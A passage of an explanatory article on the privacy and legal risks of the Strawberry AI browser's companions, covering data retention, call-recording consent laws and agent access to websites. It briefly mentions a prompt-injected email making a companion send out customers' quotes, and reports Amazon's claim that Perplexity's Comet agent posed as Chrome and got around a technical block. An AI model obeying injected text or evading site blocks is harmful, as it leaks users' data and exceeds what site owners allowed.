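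Keeping passwords on the device has limited benefit, because someone who stole both the keys for connected apps and the means to decrypt them might reach a customer's email or CRM without a password. Strawberry says it keeps the decryption keys in a separate system that model suppliers can't access.

Problem reports can contain personal data, which is easy to overlook. In July, a report contained an app log. Now, a recruiter who reports a frozen page may also send the company a screenshot of a candidate's profile unless they untick the box first.

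Strawberry promises not to train AI models on customers' personal data, or let its suppliers do so, without written consent. It also turns off storage by model suppliers "where the provider supports such settings". In 2025 the company said that suppliers typically kept chats for 30 days, so customers may want to ask which ones still keep data. Customers get 30 days' notice of a new supplier. If they object and Strawberry can't offer an alternative, they can end the affected part of the service. After a contract ends, the company has 90 days to delete the data and up to 90 more to clear its backups.

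The agreement also allows an optional feature called Activity Memory, which takes screenshots to build a record of a user's work. It can capture other programs as well as the browser. The feature is off by default and may not be available to everyone. An employer may have to consult a works council or, in Sweden, negotiate with a union before using it.

At the launch of version 1.0, Stanciuc reported that companies could keep customer data within the EU. The June agreement doesn't describe this option. It names a company in San Francisco as the processor and allows transfers outside Europe under standard EU contract terms. In May, Strawberry said it hosted data in both the United States and the EU.

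EU storage may not keep all customer data in the EU. If Strawberry stores Tallby's chats in Stockholm but sends each page to a model in Virginia, Tallby's customer data still leaves the EU. A buyer should ask which plans offer EU storage and whether it includes model processing, backups, problem reports and connected apps. If an employee connects a personal ChatGPT subscription, OpenAI's terms for that account apply to the chats, and Strawberry's promises may not cover them.

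The company's May documentation listed the SOC 2 security standard as a goal. The auditor Prescient Assurance has since issued a SOC 2 Type 1 report, dated 13 May 2026. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's security controls on one date, not whether they worked over the following months.

Under the data agreement, a successful prompt injection that exposes personal data counts as a data breach, and Strawberry must inform the customer without undue delay. The customer generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. So in the earlier hostile email example, the salesperson who discovers that a companion sent out other customers' quotes should report it internally the same day, even if the only personal data in them is a few names.

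### Recording a call without a visible bot

Strawberry records calls without a visible bot, so it is up to the salesperson to tell Eva Lind that the call is being recorded. Strawberry's recording guide explains microphone settings and notifications but doesn't tell users to ask the other participants for permission.

Whether the salesperson may record without asking depends on where the people on the call are.

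| Place | Is one participant's consent enough under the recording law? | What can follow from a secret recording |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes, for a conversation in which that person takes part | Usually no crime, but the company may breach the GDPR |
| Germany | No, for a private conversation | A fine or up to three years in prison, as well as GDPR claims |
| California | No, if the conversation is confidential | A fine or jail, and damages of $5,000 per violation or more |

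The Swedish rule protects the salesperson from prosecution for secret recording, but the GDPR still requires the employer to have a legal basis and to tell Eva Lind about the recording. The rule covers only conversations in which the salesperson takes part. If the browser is still recording after a meeting and two colleagues start talking once the salesperson has left the room, the rule does not cover their conversation. Recording it by accident would probably not be a crime, because the Swedish offence requires intent, but the company would still have a recording it had no right to make.

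Strawberry can also save a recording made in chat as a meeting when it detects a conversation. Someone who dictates a note beside a colleague could therefore save the colleague's words without meaning to.

A salesperson on an international call can't rely on their own country's law. In 2006 California's Supreme Court applied the state's consent rule to a brokerage whose staff in Georgia had recorded calls with Californian clients. The court held that California law protected those clients even though Georgia allowed recording with one person's consent.

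The simplest solution is to follow the strictest rule on every call. The salesperson can mention recording and AI notes in the invitation, ask again before starting, and take notes by hand if anyone objects. They also need to ask people who join late. The company should also decide who can read the transcript and when to delete it, since Eva Lind's agreement to meeting notes doesn't automatically cover sharing them with a ten-person sales team.

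### What a login authorises

Strawberry's *full reference for language models* describes companions as working "signed in as you". A website's owner may still object to software using the user's account, and courts do not accept that the user's permission is always enough.

Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser in a federal court in California in November 2025, under federal and state laws against unauthorised computer access. Amazon argued that Comet's agent entered customers' accounts after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop, presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, got around a technical block, and put customers' data at risk.

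Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the customer and should have the same rights, and that the customer's login details stay on their own device. It accused Amazon of wanting people to see more adverts, which an agent has no reason to look at.

In March 2026 the judge temporarily ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site, finding strong evidence that Comet had the users' permission but not Amazon's. Later that month, a federal appeals court temporarily paused the order. Neither decision was a final judgment, so a company that wants to use companions on Amazon should first check the status of the appeal.

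The order followed an older case in which the same appeals court ruled, in 2016, that Power Ventures had broken the federal law by continuing to enter Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account holders had agreed. A salesperson who has received no such warning is in a better position than Power Ventures or Perplexity, but can still break a site's terms without breaking a law against hacking.

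LinkedIn's user agreement prohibits using bots or other unauthorised automated methods to open its pages, download contacts or send messages. It also bans software, including browser add-ons, that copies profiles. LinkedIn can restrict or close the account of anyone who breaks these rules, which would be serious for a recruiter who depends on it.

A website's terms can prohibit copying that the law otherwise allows. In LinkedIn's dispute with the data company hiQ, a US appeals court found in 2022 that copying public profiles probably didn't violate the federal law on computer access. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015, in a case between Ryanair and a price comparison site, that a website can restrict copying by contract even when no copyright or database right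 protects its data.

Strawberry's usage policy is hard to reconcile with its marketing. The policy forbids customers to collect data in breach of a site's terms or to get around bot detection, yet Strawberry's published comparison with Comet and Atlas included a task to find at least 150 leads on LinkedIn. A customer who repeated that task without LinkedIn's permission would appear to break both LinkedIn's agreement and Strawberry's policy. Under Strawberry's terms, the customer would have to deal with the consequences. It is also unclear whether a user who solves a CAPTCHA so that a companion can continue is getting around bot detection, because a person did solve it but sites use CAPTCHAs to check that a person will be using the page.

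Using a connected app carries less legal risk than working through a logged-in page. When Tallby's salesperson connects HubSpot, HubSpot can tell that the request comes from software, lists the permissions requested and can revoke them later. When the browser relies on the salesperson's login cookie instead, the site has agreed only to the salesperson's visit. A connected app still carries some legal risk, because the employer may not have authorised the connection and the people in the database keep their rights under the GDPR.

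For LinkedIn, the cautious choice is to search and send messages by hand, or through tools LinkedIn has approved, and to use the companion for the rest. It could check names the recruiter has chosen against Tallby's recruitment system, or draft a message for the recruiter to paste in. This loses much of the time saving that Strawberry advertises to recruiters.
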